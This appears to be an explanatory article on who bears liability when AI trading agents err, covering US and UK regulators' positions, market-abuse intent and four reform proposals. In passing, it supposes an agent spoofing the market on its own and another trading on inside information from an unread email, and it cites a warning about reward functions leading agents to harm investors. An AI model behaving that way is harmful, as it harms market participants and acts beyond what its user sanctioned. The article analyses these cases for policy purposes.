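On 23 June 2026, House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman put 13 questions about agentic trading to SEC Chairman Paul Atkins. Foster and Sherman (2026) asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent would "alter, limit, or absolve" the broker of any of its duties. They also asked what liability AI developers have, when an agent or its developer must register as a broker, dealer or investment adviser, and whether agents or the people who control them must act in the user's best interest.

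Foster and Sherman also asked whether the SEC had required or recommended order-size limits, trade approvals, transaction logs or a process for customer disputes. An order-size limit could have prevented the $3,400 mistake, and a dispute process would have given the customer a cheaper way to claim the money back. They urged the SEC to return to its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software, which it had withdrawn in 2025.

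The members asked for answers by 31 July. The data blog elmerdata.ai (2026), in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, found no public reply by 13 August, and none appears to have followed. The lack of a public reply is weak evidence of what the SEC thinks, because the members belong to the minority party and can't compel an answer, and agencies often reply to such letters late or in private.

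Atkins had already explained his general approach in May, in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*. He rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new regulatory regime and promised not to dictate which models firms use, but said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". According to Mondaq, he had also warned in March that prescriptive mandates aren't the answer to every new technology.

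His principle works well if the broker supplies the agent. If Public's software turned "$500" into 500 shares, Public deployed the tool. But elmerdata.ai points out that it is much less clear who deployed an agent when the broker provides the account, another company provides the model and the customer connects them. Each of the three could plausibly claim that one of the others did.

FINRA's position leaves the same gap. Its 2026 oversight report warned that a badly designed reward function could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors, and made firms responsible for setting up a framework to supervise such tools, according to Finder. In October, FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, said that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. He also wants identifiable people at each firm to answer for the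 results. This is fairly clear when the agent is the broker's own, but when it is a customer's, the broker might have only the duties it already has when a customer places an order without advice.

More detailed guidance may not come soon. In October, the head of the SEC's investment management division told advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands" and warned that guidance might be "too limited and too late", as Jarvis (2026) reported. This is fair advice for a firm with lawyers and compliance staff, but it doesn't help a customer find out who owes the $3,400.

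### What British regulators expect

Britain's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators issued a joint statement on 30 October through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that the regulators want businesses to consider how consumers give an agent permission, who is responsible if something goes wrong and how consumers can put it right.

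The forum had already warned in March, in a passage quoted by Wiggin, that greater autonomy, opaque interactions between agents and cascading errors "may make it harder to establish responsibility".

The FCA followed on 24 November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to The Paypers, a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether the firm builds an AI system or buys it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* adds that firms that break existing rules could face fines or prosecution, and that the FCA can ban individuals from regulated work.

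The FCA is also clearer than the SEC about developers. A company can't avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider, because authorisation depends on what its agent does. Whether the company needs it can therefore change after launch. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) gives the example of a budgeting assistant that starts recommending loans, which could make its provider a credit broker. Similarly, a research assistant that gains an order tool may need a new legal assessment even if its name and model stay the same.

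The FCA's guidance also covers agents that customers bring themselves. Firms should work out how to recognise such an agent, what the customer has agreed to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help. The FCA asks firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls. It neither bans nor requires accepting these payments, so each firm has to weigh the liability.

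That liability is hard to estimate. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that British payment companies generally bear the cost of unauthorised transactions, but that it is unclear what counts as "unauthorised" when a customer gives an agent a budget of £100 a month. If the agent spends £80 on useless data, the customer can argue that nobody authorised that purchase, while the bank can argue that the customer authorised the budget. A cautious bank might refuse agents' payments until a regulator or court settles the question.

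The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in October that the regulator isn't asking for new powers yet. But Legal 500 reports that the FCA's rules on major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. One mistaken $9,000 order probably wouldn't qualify. If the same unclear field affected thousands of accounts, a report from the first firm to notice could help others correct it. A British customer can also take a complaint about an authorised firm to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, which makes small claims more practical than in court.

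### When nobody intended to break the law

A trade that harms other people raises a different problem, because many market-abuse offences depend on the trader's intent. American law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. Suppose the customer's agent repeatedly posts large bids and cancels them after selling at a better price. The customer asked only for profit and may never have heard of spoofing. The model's developer doesn't know about the trades, and the model isn't a legal person that a court could punish. Prosecutors might find repeated apparent spoofing in the order log but no person who had the required intent.

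With older programs, a trader's instructions to the programmer could be evidence of intent. In 2015, an American jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of spoofing with automated orders, after the program's designer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". A language model can arrive at the same tactic without anyone asking for it.

Software makers are even further from the trade. American prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company built software for the Flash Crash trader Navinder Sarao, but dropped the case in 2019 after a jury failed to reach a verdict.

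Another approach is to look at what the programmer knew or believed when writing the program. Singapore's highest court did this in 2020 in *Quoine v B2C2*, a contract dispute over crypto trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. This approach makes sense for a program that always responds to the same data in the same way, but it works poorly for a language model, whose owner often can't predict the next trade.

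A customer can be liable without deliberate wrongdoing. Recklessness is enough for some American fraud claims, so a customer who ignored a week of alerts about cancelled bids would be in a weaker position than one who had no warning. British and EU civil rules on market manipulation cover orders likely to give a false or misleading signal, generally without proof of intent. The customer could face a penalty under those rules for the agent's bids, although criminal charges would normally require more than a misleading signal.

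An American insider-trading case usually depends on whether the trader was aware of the inside information. If an agent reads an email about a merger that its owner hasn't opened, and then buys the shares, the owner may not have known about the merger. Anderson (2026), a securities lawyer, recommends that firms consider whether they can audit the information that enters an agent, including any inside information.

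None of the 13 questions from Congress is about whose intent should count. Regulators can partly avoid the problem by penalising firms for inadequate controls. Knight Capital and Citigroup both paid penalties for weak controls, and no regulator had to show that either firm meant to disrupt the market. The duty to maintain such controls doesn't apply to private customers, though. A customer's best evidence of innocent intent would be a clear ban on illegal trades in the prompt, regular checks of the order log, and a record of stopping the agent quickly when something looked wrong. A customer who sees the cancelled bids and leaves the agent running can no longer plausibly claim ignorance.

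### What four proposals would change

Lawmakers could move some of the risk away from customers by making the agent's deployer strictly liable, requiring registration, requiring insurance, or requiring brokers to supervise agents. Each would affect the mistaken drug-company order differently.

| Proposal | Who would bear the $3,400 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the deployer | The customer or the company offering the agent, depending on the definition | Separating mistakes from unlucky trades |
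| Registration of agents or their developers | Often still the customer, unless the registered firm broke a duty | Registration doesn't itself provide compensation |
| Compulsory insurance or a bond | The insurer or the bond, up to a limit | One fault can produce many claims at once |
| A duty on brokers to supervise agents | The broker, if it should have stopped the order | Brokers may refuse outside agents |

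Strict liability makes someone pay for harm without proof of fault. It would help a trader harmed by an agent's spoofing, who wouldn't need to show that anyone intended it. But if the customer counts as the deployer for connecting the agent, strict liability wouldn't change who pays any of the $3,400. To change that, the law would have to name the company that offers the agent to the public as the liable party.

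It would also need to define what counts as a mistake. The drug-company order is easy to judge because the customer named an amount. If the customer had only asked the agent to "find promising shares", the same $9,000 purchase might have been a legitimate choice that turned out badly. If a company had to pay for every loss while customers kept every gain, customers would have free insurance and a reason to take large risks.

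Companies could share the cost of a proven mistake. Freshfields (2026) suggests that British rules on payment fraud might offer a model for fraud involving agents. There, the payment company that sent the money must reimburse most victims, up to £85,000, and it splits the cost equally with the company that received the money. A similar split between the broker and the software maker would cost each $1,700, and the customer wouldn't have to prove which was more at fault. But the British rules cover people tricked into paying a fraudster, and extending them to trading mistakes would be a much larger step than extending them to fraud involving agents.

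Registration would make most sense for companies whose software chooses the trades. Anderson looks at how much authority the customer has delegated. He distinguishes telling software to buy a set quantity at a set price, which may only make an ordinary order easier to place, from letting it develop and carry out a strategy. Staff at the CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, have taken a similar approach to simpler software. According to Mondaq's *Regulation By Rulemaking*, they agreed in September not to pursue makers of software that "passively enables" trading for failing to register as introducing brokers, if the makers meet certain conditions. An agent that chooses the trades is hard to call passive, so its developer probably couldn't rely on this relief.

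A registered adviser has to keep records and put its clients' interests first, and the SEC can inspect it, which can lead to compensation. In 2011, the investment firm AXA Rosenberg agreed to pay clients $217 million after concealing a coding error in its investment model. But clients generally can't sue for trading losses under the federal law on advisers. In the example, registration would give the customer a company to complain to and a record of the error, but perhaps no money.

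Insurance could provide the money, depending on what it covers. Liability insurance pays only when the insured company is liable, so it would pay nothing if the software maker's licence validly excluded liability. Insurance for the customer's own losses would avoid that problem. If 1% of customers had a $3,400 mistake each year, the average claim cost would be $34 per customer, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. A bond, money a company sets aside for claims, could run out much sooner. A $1 million bond would cover about 294 such claims, but only about 15% of the losses if a faulty update caused the same mistake in 2,000 accounts.

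Requiring brokers to supervise agents could prevent the loss as well as cover it. The duty could be quite narrow, with the customer setting a maximum order size when connecting the agent and the broker having to ask the customer to confirm anything larger. With a $1,000 maximum, the broker would have held the order for 500 shares, and the customer could have corrected it to $500 worth. If the broker had failed to ask, it would owe $3,400. The market access rule doesn't require brokers to apply a maximum that the customer chose.

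This version also addresses the brokers' best objection, since they would only have to compare a number in the order with one the customer had given them. They wouldn't need to read the prompt or judge whether the drug company was a good investment. A broader duty to review whether each trade is wise would make brokers responsible for decisions they can't see and give them a strong reason to refuse outside agents altogether.
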